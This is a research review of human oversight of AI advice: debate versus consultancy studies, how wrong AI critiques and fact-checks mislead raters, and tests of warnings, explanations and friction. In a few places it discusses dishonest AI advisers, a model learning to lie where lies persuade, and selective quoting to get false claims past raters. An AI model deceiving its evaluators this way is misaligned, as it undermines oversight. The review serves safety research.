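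Other AI judges responded differently to debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is below chance. Carro and colleagues tested consultancy only with Claude Sonnet 4, so we don't know whether the stronger judges would also have resisted a single dishonest adviser.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied errors that a model made naturally, not ones it was assigned to defend. A strong model solved a programming problem or visual puzzle and argued for its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the debate version, a critic also stated whether it agreed. Adding the critic reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10 percentage points in three of five pairings of models. In the other two, it made no difference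 to the judge's performance.

In those two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge did less of its own checking when a critic was present. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the judge had checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of those without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those with one. Five pairings are too few for a general rule, but they are a reason to test, before giving a judge an AI assistant, whether it will still check solutions itself.

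### When the model gives its own answer

Judges in a standard consultancy have no reason to assume that the consultant is right, but people evaluating a capable AI usually have reason to assume that the AI is. Recchia and colleagues therefore studied people who knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

In Study 1, the live-conversation experiment described earlier, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The errors were natural, in that an early ChatGPT model had originally got exactly one of each person's four questions wrong. Participants estimated the probability of each answer, talked with the model for as long as they liked, and estimated again. They could not look anything up elsewhere. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both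 answers before the conversation.

The researchers measured changes of belief in log-odds. The odds of an answer are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

log-odds = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 75% has 1.10, 90% has 2.20 and 99% has 4.60. Going from 50% to 59% and from 90% to 99% both add nine percentage points, but the second changes the log-odds far more because it removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt.

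Participants' belief in the model's original answer rose by an average of 1.51 in log-odds when that answer was right, and still rose by 0.80 when it was wrong. For someone who began at 50%, these changes would lead to about 82% and 69%. Participants could therefore partly tell right answers from wrong ones.

The average rise across all questions was 1.33. Someone with no view of their own, who knew only that the model was right three times in four, should move by 1.10. Participants therefore moved somewhat further towards the model than its record justified, though they had not been told its exact accuracy and may have learned something from the conversation.

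The evaluators' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by adopting the model's original answers.

Reading arguments for both answers made people more cautious. Their belief in the model's answer rose by 1.07, compared with 1.60 for people who did not read both arguments. They were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the benefit needs confirmation. The arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall. The caution also worsened people's Brier scores (0.376 versus 0.329, where lower is better), probably because the model was usually right, so confidence in its answers usually improved the score.

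### Checking online

Study 2 gave people much better conditions for catching errors. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's recorded answer and reasoning, gave a second estimate, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was again right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

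Participants' own research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This also happened in a second wave, in which participants earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the effect to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. For example, an answer to a legal question might state three rules correctly and then apply the wrong one. A participant who looks up the rules finds that all three are genuine and trusts the conclusion more.

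GPT-4's natural errors may have occurred on questions where the material online is misleading. If so, people might have reached the same wrong answers without seeing GPT-4's. An experimenter could test this by giving one group a wrong answer and another group no answer to the same questions, then comparing the answers the groups reach after researching them.

Recchia and colleagues did have a group without AI, but it had only ten people.

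| Group | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer | Half of 106 | 74% | 4 points |
| GPT-4's answer and list of things to look up | Half of 106 | 73% | 6 points |
| Online research only | 10 | 73% | 12 points |

Neither group that received GPT-4's answers did better than it would have by copying them. The list of things to look up did not help either, and in the first wave, people who received it did slightly worse. Experts judged that only about 40% of the list's suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

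Seeing GPT-4's answers may have pulled both good and bad researchers towards GPT-4's own accuracy, though only ten people worked without AI, too few to be sure. Two of those ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who saw the answers, and two others scored only 50% and 58%.

### The earlier success with chatbots

These results contrast with the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people and a language model did better together than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues point out that people can achieve such a gain without evaluating the model's arguments, by answering the questions they know and deferring to the model on the rest.

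On 100 questions with four options each, a person who knows 40 answers and guesses the rest gets 55 right on average. A model gets 65 right, made up of 26 of the 40 that the person knows and 39 of the other 60. If the person follows the rule, keeping their own answers to the 40 and using the model's for the other 60, they get 40 + 39 = 79 right, well above either score. If a better model also got all 40 of the person's known questions right, it would score 79 alone and the person would add nothing.

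The evidence that people followed this rule is the length of their conversations. On factual questions, people who ended up right sent an average of 4.5 messages, and those who ended up wrong sent 5.6. In a replication by Bowman and colleagues, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If people had succeeded by cross-examining the model, one might expect longer conversations to end better. The pattern fits the rule but doesn't prove it, because people probably also talk longer about questions they find hard. On questions about a long text, the two groups' conversations did not differ in length.

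### Is an adviser that lies half the time a fair test?

A judge who always agrees with the consultant scores 50%, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Critics object that consultancy therefore penalises deferring to the AI, which usually serves people well because real assistants are right far more than half the time. In a debate the two advisers disagree, so the judge has nobody to defer to and the habit does no harm, which makes the comparison favour debate.

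As in the COVID-19 study, debate would lose its advantage if the single adviser were honest often enough. At the rates Michael and colleagues measured with human advisers, consultancy would match debate's 84% accuracy if the consultant were honest about 86% of the time, and would exceed it if the consultant were honest more often.

Elasky and colleagues add that forcing a model to defend an answer it would not endorse can make consultancy artificially weak, so they prefer open consultancy. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with a modern frontier model.

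The difficulty of beating open consultancy depends on how the adviser learned to choose which answer to defend. Fabien Roger, who proposed the method in 2024, wanted to reward the model during training for convincing the evaluator. Such a model would learn to pick whichever answer it could defend more persuasively, even if that answer was wrong. Kenton et al. and Recchia et al. left out this training, so their advisers mostly gave their best guess at the right answer. We can therefore infer little from their tests about an adviser that has learned when lying is rewarded.

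According to Recchia and colleagues, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) criticise consultancy with assigned answers as a benchmark and propose another alternative, which is to measure how much a method rewards telling the truth over deceiving. A simple version is the rate at which an adviser persuades the judge of right answers minus the rate for wrong answers. The difference is 48 percentage points (88 − 40) for the human consultants but only 21 for GPT-4o in the COVID-19 study, so training a model to persuade those judges would have rewarded truthfulness much less.

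This version also provides a defence of the 50% liar. When exactly half of the assigned answers are wrong, average accuracy is

accuracy = ½ × (share persuaded when right + 1 − share persuaded when wrong)

so the advantage of telling the truth is always twice the accuracy minus 100 percentage points. An accuracy of 74% means an advantage of 48 points, and the 84% for human debate means 68. In the consultancies that Carro and colleagues ran with people, accuracy was 48.8%, so telling the truth gave the consultant no advantage at all. The even split is therefore a poor guide to how accurate people will be with an ordinary assistant, but a reasonable way to measure whether judges give an adviser any reason to be honest.

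If a lie is more persuasive than the truth on one question in ten, a model that chooses which side to argue could learn to lie on exactly those questions. When sides are assigned at random, only about a tenth of the model's arguments for wrong answers fall on those questions, so an average across all questions can still hide the problem.

Judges in debate experiments usually don't know which answer the model would give if simply asked, but people who evaluate a deployed system often know or can guess. Study 2 suggests that this knowledge affects how they interpret everything they read afterwards. Recchia and colleagues call this an implicit consultancy effect and recommend testing methods such as debate on judges who have already seen the model's answer.

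## How wrong critiques and fact-checks affect people who rate AI outputs

In a consultancy, the adviser argues for an answer. People who rate AI outputs more often get a critique, which points out faults in the output, or a fact-check, which compares its claims with sources. An answer is either right or wrong, but a critique can mislead a rater in several ways.

Suppose a chatbot's summary of a drug trial gives the wrong dose, and a critique objects only that the summary leaves out the hospital's name. The objection is true but trivial, and a rater who treats the critique as a complete review will miss the wrong dose. A critique might also say that a correct dose is wrong, and a rater who believes it will mark down a sound summary.

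*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) gives examples from reviews of the files that tell AI coding agents how to work on a software project. One file referred to a folder that did not exist. A human reviewer noticed the mistake, but the AI tool OpenCode praised the file for its correct folder structure. In another case, a human confirmed that a file named the current long-term version of Java, while Codex and Claude both told the author to update it to Java 25. The paper calls this an invented version, but Java 25 became a long-term release in September 2025. The critique may have been wrong when the developers wrote the file and right later, so experimenters who label a critique false should record the date the label applies to.

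False alarms can also make people ignore real faults. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), a developer describes missing real problems because reviewers start to ignore the feedback when too much of it is false. In the survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 56% of developers reported dismissing or flagging inaccurate AI comments, and 46% were often worried that overreliance on AI makes reviews shallower. Developers can report only the inaccurate comments they noticed, so the survey can't measure how many they wrongly accepted.

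### What planted false critiques would show

An experimenter can measure the harm by taking outputs whose faults, if any, are known and randomly assigning each rater to see a true critique, a misleading one or no critique. The invented results below show how to read such an experiment.

| Output | Critique | Raters who find a serious fault |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | None | 15% |
| Sound | Invents a serious fault | 45% |
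| Flawed | None | 50% |
| Flawed | Mentions only a trivial fault | 35% |

The critique that invents a fault leads an extra 30% of raters to reject sound work. The critique that raises only a trivial fault lowers the share of raters who find the real one by 15 percentage points, presumably because some of them stop looking. An experimenter who counted only how often raters accept false claims would miss this second harm, because the trivial critique contains nothing false.

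The experiment needs sound outputs as well as flawed ones. Suppose 10 of 100 chatbot answers have a serious fault, and an AI critic reports faults in eight of them but also in 18 of the 90 sound answers. A rater who believes every critique will catch eight flawed answers and wrongly mark down 18 sound ones. An experiment that used only flawed answers would make this rater look excellent, because it would leave out the 18 mistakes.

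No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned false written critiques to raters in this way. Most of the evidence comes from natural errors.

### An experiment with planted scores

In the closest experiment, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026, *EduPanel*) built an AI judge that rates teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing, then planted wrong scores in its output. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on ten qualities without help. They then saw the AI's score and written reasons for each rating, marked how far they agreed with the AI on a five-point scale, and could revise their own score. The instructions warned them that the AI could be wrong, but didn't mention that its scores had been altered.

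The researchers replaced 34 of the 120 AI scores with ones at least two points higher or lower. They left eight of these out of the analysis because the experts had no clear consensus or nobody could have found the error from the video alone. The table shows how often experts disagreed with the AI, meaning they marked their agreement as 1 or 2.

| AI score | Number of scores | Experts disagreed |
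|---|---|---|
| Planted, too high | 9 | 51% |
| Planted, too low | 17 | 40% |
| Unaltered and within one point of the reference score | 80 | 10% |

Experts objected to 44% of the planted scores. They caught 29% of those two points off and 55% of those four points off. If every other response counts as acceptance, they accepted 90% of the right scores and 56% of the wrong ones. That gives a d′ of 1.13, compared with 0.67 for the judges in the COVID-19 consultancy study, so the experts were better at telling right advice from wrong.

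However, the experts already had their own scores to compare with the AI's. An expert who had given a video a 4 could object to a planted 2 without checking anything. Dong and colleagues also describe replacing the scores but not the written reasons. If praise for a video's diagrams remained next to a planted 2, experts could have noticed the mismatch. The experiment is therefore better evidence about wrong scores than about false critiques.

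Experts rarely adopted a wrong score, even when they failed to object to it. They revised 21% of their 312 ratings on the planted items, and 17% of those revisions moved towards the planted score and away from the reference. That is about 11 ratings, or less than 4% of the total. The experts had already committed to a score and could keep it with no effort, so raters who see the AI's score first might follow it much more often.

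The paper's other revision figures are harder to believe. Experts reportedly revised 17% of their ratings where the AI was right, but all of these revisions fell on 19% of the items. Both figures can be right only if about nine in ten experts revised their rating on each of those items.

### Early research on AI critics

Before anyone planted errors in an AI's evaluations, researchers tested whether critiques help people find flaws planted in the work being evaluated. Saunders and colleagues asked raters to list the faults in summaries. Some raters also saw eight AI-written critiques, which they could copy or edit. In deliberately misleading summaries, these raters found the intended flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for raters without the critiques.

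The people who wrote the misleading summaries then judged whether the raters' critiques were valid. They accepted 71% of critiques from assisted raters and 73% from unassisted ones, so AI assistance did not seem to lower the quality of the critiques much.

But the assisted raters submitted many more critiques, so the number of invalid ones still rose. Assisted raters averaged 0.96 valid critiques per summary, versus 0.62 for unassisted raters. Together with the percentages, these averages imply about 0.39 invalid critiques per summary with help and 0.23 without, an increase of roughly 70%. The increase matters if the score depends on how many faults a rater lists.

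Critiques also lowered the scores of ordinary AI-written summaries. Without critiques, raters found fault with 54% of these summaries and gave an average score of 5.6 out of 7. With critiques, they found fault with 78% and gave an average of 4.9. There was no independent record of the faults in these summaries, so we don't know how much of the drop was justified.

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to find bugs in code. In one condition, contractors edited CriticGPT's critique into their own review. They often deleted its comments, and less often added new ones. Their reviews were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone, but had a higher rate of invented bugs and trivial complaints. That rate was still lower than in CriticGPT's own critiques, so the contractors evidently removed some of the bad comments and kept others.

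The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, they asked reviewers to assess the answer with the critique. In 24% of cases, reviewers agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second rater gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

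Many of these problems were surely real. But the reviewers' agreement was the only evidence that the critiques were right, so some of the difference could come from people who believed false critiques. The answers the critic singled out may also have been worse than average.

### Faults that the critique leaves out

A critique can also make people search less for faults themselves. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), researchers planted bugs in code and gave some developers an automated review to start from. These developers found no more of the planted bugs than those who worked alone, and they found hardly any that the automated review had missed. Another group started from a review that listed every planted bug, and usually kept them all.

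The developers' final reviews therefore depended heavily on what the first review contained. The omission errors in Skitka's flight simulator followed the same pattern: people missed events that the automated aid had not announced. The paper warns companies about this effect, although developers with automated reviews did no worse overall than those without. They seem to have found bugs on the list but missed some that they would otherwise have found themselves.

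When several raters see the same critique, they may all miss the same faults. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper using one shared AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper had originally received 3, 6, 6 and 8 at a machine-learning conference. Four ratings are too few to prove anything, but they illustrate a risk for projects that average several people's scores. Averaging reduces errors that differ between raters, but not an error they all took from the same critique.

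### Which parts of a fact-check mislead raters

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) separated the parts of an AI fact-check to see which ones help. They used 1,918 sentences from real answers by Google's chatbot Gemini. Trained raters had already labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The fact-checker, also a Gemini model, worked in five steps.

1. It split the sentence into separate factual claims.
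2. It searched the web for evidence on each claim.
3. It selected word-for-word quotes from the search results.
4. It explained whether the quotes supported each claim.
5. It gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the majority verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence.

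The AI was right about 87.7% of all the sentences, while paid online raters working without help were right about 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of the raters. It makes sense to leave these sentences to people, but it was unclear whether advice from a less accurate AI would help them.

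Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of help with no help, using different raters for each. Eight showed combinations of the search results, quotes, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The ninth showed two complete fact-checks with opposite verdicts, similar to a one-round debate. All raters who got help read warnings that the AI might mislead them. These are the results on the 280 low-confidence sentences for no help and the two most informative forms of help.

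| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in the row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%.

Search results and quotes significantly improved raters' accuracy when the AI was right and did not detectably reduce it when the AI was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but lowered accuracy by about 16 percentage points when the AI was wrong. These gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy was not significantly better than with no help.

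The difference is clearer in a signal detection analysis, where d′ measures how much more often raters agreed with the AI's verdict when it was right than when it was wrong. This measure also applies to raters who never saw the verdict.

| What raters saw | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.85 | −0.13 |
| Search results and quotes | 1.18 | −0.23 |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 0.95 | −0.60 |

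The quotes mainly helped raters tell accurate sentences from inaccurate ones, while the reasoning and verdicts mainly made them agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

When the AI was wrong, its verdict on the whole sentence did not significantly reduce raters' accuracy if they saw it alone. It did if they also saw the AI's confidence, even though the confidence score was low for all these sentences and should have made raters more careful. Neither the search results alone nor the two opposing fact-checks significantly changed accuracy, whether the AI was right or wrong. Raters may have ignored the opposing fact-checks, which had twice as much text as the next longest form of help.

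### Why the evidence did no harm

The 64.0% doesn't necessarily show that raters resisted misleading evidence. Jain and colleagues counted the AI as wrong whenever its overall verdict was wrong, but they point out that its search results and quotes may still have been accurate and useful. Suppose a chatbot writes that a bridge opened in 1932. The fact-checker finds a reliable page that gives 1932, misreads another page and calls the sentence inaccurate. A rater who sees only the quotes may well reach the right conclusion because the quotes are good evidence.

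The researchers suggest that judging each part of the fact-check separately would measure overreliance more accurately. Raters who saw only evidence had no wrong verdict to defer to, so their results can't show how well they would have resisted one.

The estimate is also fairly imprecise. Each group had about 72 raters, who each judged around 36 sentences, fewer than half of them from the low-confidence set. This implies roughly 470 ratings per group on sentences that the AI got wrong. If those ratings are treated as independent, the 2.5-point difference between evidence and no help has a margin of error of about 6 points, so a small harm is still possible.

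According to Jain and colleagues, Si and colleagues found in 2023 that people avoided overreliance in fact-checking when they were shown retrieved passages. Schmitt and colleagues found in 2024 that written explanations helped non-experts spot disinformation more accurately but led them to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong.

### Motivated and practised raters

Paying raters a bonus for accuracy did not stop wrong AI advice from misleading them. Jain and colleagues repeated three of the conditions, but offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they were at least 80% accurate. On the sentences the AI got wrong, raters working without help were 67.1% accurate when they could earn the bonus and 61.4% accurate when they could not. But seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts still significantly lowered accuracy on those sentences.

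By a later wave, the same pool of raters had become better at fact-checking with practice, and those without help correctly judged 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences. Raters who saw everything the fact-checker produced, including its confidence, correctly judged only 70.0%, significantly fewer. Search results and quotes no longer made a significant difference.

The same help can become harmful as raters improve. Someone who copied all the AI's verdicts on these sentences would be right 60.5% of the time, so the better raters are on their own, the more accuracy they lose by moving towards those verdicts. Results from beginners may therefore not hold for professional raters, or for the same people a few months later.

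Practice may also explain part of the paper's most encouraging result. The researchers combined the AI's verdicts on high-confidence sentences with people's majority votes on the rest. The combination was 89.3% accurate when people worked without help and 91.3% accurate when they saw search results and quotes, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. But the assisted votes came from a later experiment that was open to everyone who had taken part before. The researchers acknowledge that practice may have raised accuracy in that experiment, so the search results and quotes may not account for the whole 2-point gain.

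### Two suggested answers

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested a different form of help on questions ranging from science and long documents to detecting deception. Participants saw the two answers that GPT-5-mini ranked most likely, each with a short explanation. On 122 questions where the model had low confidence, this raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%.

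| GPT-5-mini's own answer | Questions | Change in people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 46 | +17.4 points |
| Wrong | 76 | +5.3 points (not significant) |

About two-thirds of the total improvement came from the 46 questions that the model got right. The paper interprets this as overreliance, but the result also fits the weaker conclusion that suggestions naturally help more when they list the right answer first. Overreliance in the strict sense would mean that wrong suggestions made people less accurate than they were alone, which did not happen on average.

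People answered few of these questions correctly without help, so their accuracy may have had little room to fall. Averages can also hide harm to some participants if others benefit. When the researchers reviewed individual answers, they found that people tended to favour the model's first suggestion and discount its second, even when the first was wrong and the second was right. They also found that wrong suggestions distracted people on tedious tasks, where accepting a suggestion saved the effort of checking.

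### Reviewing court cases

Raters did better in a study of legal review. When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, a court can rule for the plaintiff by default, after checking that the claim meets the legal requirements. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for checking debt-collection cases in Los Angeles. It recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each requirement and gives a short explanation with quotes or tables from the case files. The software checks that the quotes and tables appear in the files.

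The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without the assistant. Each student had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. The assistant raised average accuracy on the requirements by 5.3 percentage points and reduced the time per requirement by about a quarter.

Students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes. To estimate overreliance, Worledge and colleagues compared students who saw a wrong recommendation with students who reviewed the same cases unaided. The assisted students made only a few more mistakes per requirement on these cases. The benefit from correct recommendations was much larger.

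This looks inconsistent with the experiment by Jain and colleagues, where verdicts with quotes clearly did harm. Differences between the tasks could explain this. The law students had all the relevant documents, and the assistant took them to the exact page, so they could settle many questions by checking that page. They were also right on 78% to 97% of the requirements without help. The online raters judged sentences that the AI was uncertain about, using whatever they could find on the web.

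Court staff might catch fewer mistakes than the students did, because they spend only about four minutes on a case. But they have far more experience with such cases.

The study had few errors to analyse. The assistant's published accuracy implies about 100 wrong recommendations among 1,428, spread over seven requirements. Severe defects were rarer still, with only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involving a case that the court should have rejected outright. Students rejected about eight of these without the assistant and nine with it. With so few cases, even a large effect could have gone undetected.

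### What natural and planted errors can show

Studies of natural errors are good for deciding whether to give raters a particular assistant, because they include the errors it really makes, at the rate it makes them, and measure the combined effect of its benefits and harms on accuracy. The results apply only to the items in the study. Jain and colleagues tested low-confidence sentences, where the AI was wrong 39.5% of the time. Its fact-checks would mislead people less often on a typical set of sentences.

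An AI's natural errors tend to fall on hard items, so researchers also need to know how accurate unaided raters are on those items. In the fact-checking experiment, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were 41 points less accurate when the AI was wrong than when it was right. But unaided raters were also 10 points less accurate on the sentences the AI got wrong. On those sentences, raters who saw the AI's output were 16 points less accurate than unaided raters, which is a better estimate of the harm.

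Even this comparison can't show which part of a wrong fact-check misled raters. When the AI's verdict is wrong, its reasoning is usually wrong too, and its quotes may or may not be misleading. With planted errors, the experimenter can change one part and leave the others alone. For a sentence that the fact-checker got right, one group of raters could see the original quotes with a false verdict. Another group could see the correct verdict with quotes chosen to mislead, and a third could see only the misleading quotes.

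Planted critiques would also let researchers test rare failures. A study of natural errors might contain two or three cases in which an AI critic overlooks a dangerous flaw, while an experimenter can create 50. As with other planted errors, researchers would be measuring the rate of harm per bad critique, not the total harm in actual use.

The experiment with misleading quotes seems particularly worth running. Showing raters evidence without a verdict worked well when the fact-checker's task was to find the truth. But an AI could help a false sentence pass by quoting real pages word for word and leaving out the ones that contradict it, and nobody has yet measured how often raters would notice.

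## Testing remedies for overreliance

A remedy for overreliance may make people better at spotting bad advice, or it may just make them reject more advice of every kind. Either way, they accept wrong advice less often. To tell which happened, an experimenter also has to report how people respond to correct advice.

### Counting both kinds of advice

Suppose evaluators and an AI disagree on 100 two-option items, and the AI is right on 75. Without a warning, the evaluators adopt 70% of the right advice (the RAIR) and reject 50% of the wrong advice (the RSR). A warning raises the RSR by 20 percentage points and lowers the RAIR by 20.

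| | No warning | Warning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice adopted, out of 75 | 52.5 | 37.5 | −15 |
| Wrong advice rejected, out of 25 | 12.5 | 17.5 | +5 |
| Right answers | 65 | 55 | −10 |

A paper that covered only the wrong advice could truthfully report that the warning cut overreliance from 50% to 30%. Yet the evaluators got ten fewer items right with the warning. Their d′ stayed at 0.52, so they became no better at telling right advice from wrong, and only their criterion changed, from −0.26 to +0.26.

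If the AI had been right in only half of the disagreements, the warning would have saved ten answers and lost ten. Experiments that make half the advice wrong can therefore make a harmful remedy look harmless. In general, a remedy of this kind raises accuracy only if

gain in RSR × share of disagreements where the AI is wrong > loss in RAIR × share where the AI is right

When the AI is right in 75% of disagreements, a remedy improves accuracy only if it raises RSR by more than three points for each point of RAIR lost. When the AI is right in 95%, it must raise RSR by more than 19 points. A report of "no significant fall" in the use of right advice is therefore not very reassuring, because a fall too small for most experiments to detect can cancel a large gain in RSR. The warning in the example could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer did more than three times as much harm as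 rejecting a right one.

### Warnings

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments that used the invented disease and tissue images of Vicente and Matute. The simulated AI was wrong on ten of 60 images. In the first experiment, each of 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. In the other two, only some of the online participants read that AI systems are "not infallible" and can be biased. The last experiment also had a group without AI. The error rates given below for right advice are averages of the published rates for the five kinds of image on which the AI was right.

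| Experiment | Group | Errors when the AI was wrong | Errors when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No information | 29% | About 1% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | About 1% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | About 2% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | About 1% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | About 1% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | About 1% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | About 1% |
| 3 | No AI | 4% | About 3% |

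In the first experiment, students who were told the error rate made about 1.6 fewer mistakes each on the ten images with wrong advice and about 0.3 more on the other fifty. The warning probably helped overall because these images were so easy to check. Warnings help much less when people can't check the answer.

The results also don't consistently support the paper's advice to emphasise an AI's error rate. The "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly. The general warning nearly halved errors in the second experiment, but the same words made almost no difference in the third.

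In the third experiment, after the AI was turned off, people who had read the warning misclassified 15% of the critical images, compared with 24% for people who had not read it and 6% for people who never had the AI. The difference between the warned and unwarned groups, which is the direct test of the warning, was not significant. The paper nonetheless concludes that the warning reduced the bias people had learned, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group without AI.

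### Explanations

Explanations, which should help people spot an AI's errors, can instead make them accept more of its recommendations, both right and wrong, without improving the joint performance of person and AI, according to *Is That Clear?* (2026). *Warning people about the risk of AI error* cites a meta-analysis in which explanations made no significant difference to that performance. Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern in either d′ or the criterion across 16 experimental conditions with explanations, which covered more than 50,000 decisions.

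These averages may hide cases where explanations work. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) had 200 people read short biographies and pick each person's profession from five options. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and about half also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced it. The researchers measured a biography's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it without AI. The highlights made people less likely to accept wrong predictions on easy biographies, but this effect disappeared as difficulty rose, and on the hardest biographies the highlights may have made people more likely to accept them.

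So this kind of explanation helped where people needed it least. The researchers analysed only the trials with wrong predictions, so the highlights may also have made people reject correct ones.

Zhang and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with more encouraging results. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced overreliance on difficult mazes when they made the AI's answer easy to verify. Wang and Yin found that explanations improved reliance on a task people knew something about, where they could check the explanation against their own knowledge, but not on a less familiar one.

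### Different support for different tasks

Cohen and colleagues compared several kinds of support on two tasks, with 20 students in each group. Every student answered ten questions, chosen so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. The table shows the results for law-school admission questions. "Corrected" means the student rejected the AI's wrong answer and found the right one.

| What students saw | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Accuracy |
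|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and a probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The AI's explanations improved both rates, which is rare among these remedies. An explanation of a logic question sets out steps that readers can check, so it may help them reject a bad answer as well as accept a good one. Even so, students failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

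The paper prints the same test statistic for accuracy and for corrections, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake. If the 80 wrong-advice trials in each group were independent, the 20-point gain in corrections would have a margin of error of about 15 points. The gain is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

The ranking was different on visual puzzles with a missing panel, though the differences were not significant. Students who saw the AI's explanations followed 84.2% of its right answers but corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones, while those who saw probabilities followed 75.8% and corrected 37.5%. In a separate experiment on the same kind of puzzle, adding an explanation to the AI's answer left accuracy almost unchanged (49.8% before, 48.8% after) but made students more confident.

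Cohen and colleagues conclude that the form of support should match the task. People may find a verbal explanation harder to use when it describes a spatial pattern than when it describes a verbal argument. But the two tasks also used different AI models, whose explanations and probabilities differed in quality, so the difference in results may not be due to the task.

### Friction before acceptance

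Another approach, called a cognitive forcing function or friction, is to make people stop and think before they can accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it by showing 199 people photographs of meals. They asked them to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

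Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or answer alone first. These are the results for finding the ingredient.

| | Advice shown immediately | Friction |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with wrong advice | 64% | 48% |
| Right answers when the advice was wrong | 8% | 27% |
| Right answers when the advice was right | About 72% | About 67% |
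| Right answers overall | 56% | 57% |

The paper does not report accuracy when the AI's advice was right, but it can be calculated from the other figures. Without friction, for example, it is (56 − 0.25 × 8) ÷ 0.75 = 72%. Friction therefore seems to have lowered accuracy by about five points on the three-quarters of meals where the AI was right. In overall accuracy, that loss offset most of the 19-point gain on the other quarter. People without AI found the right ingredient in 49% of the meals the AI got wrong, so friction restored less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice.

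On the complete decision, which also required choosing the best replacement, agreement with wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that was not significant.

Participants found the friction designs more complex. People who trusted and liked their design more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so choosing the design with the best user ratings might well mean choosing the wrong one. Buçinca and colleagues also report that friction helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. That difference appeared in the complete decision, but both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient.

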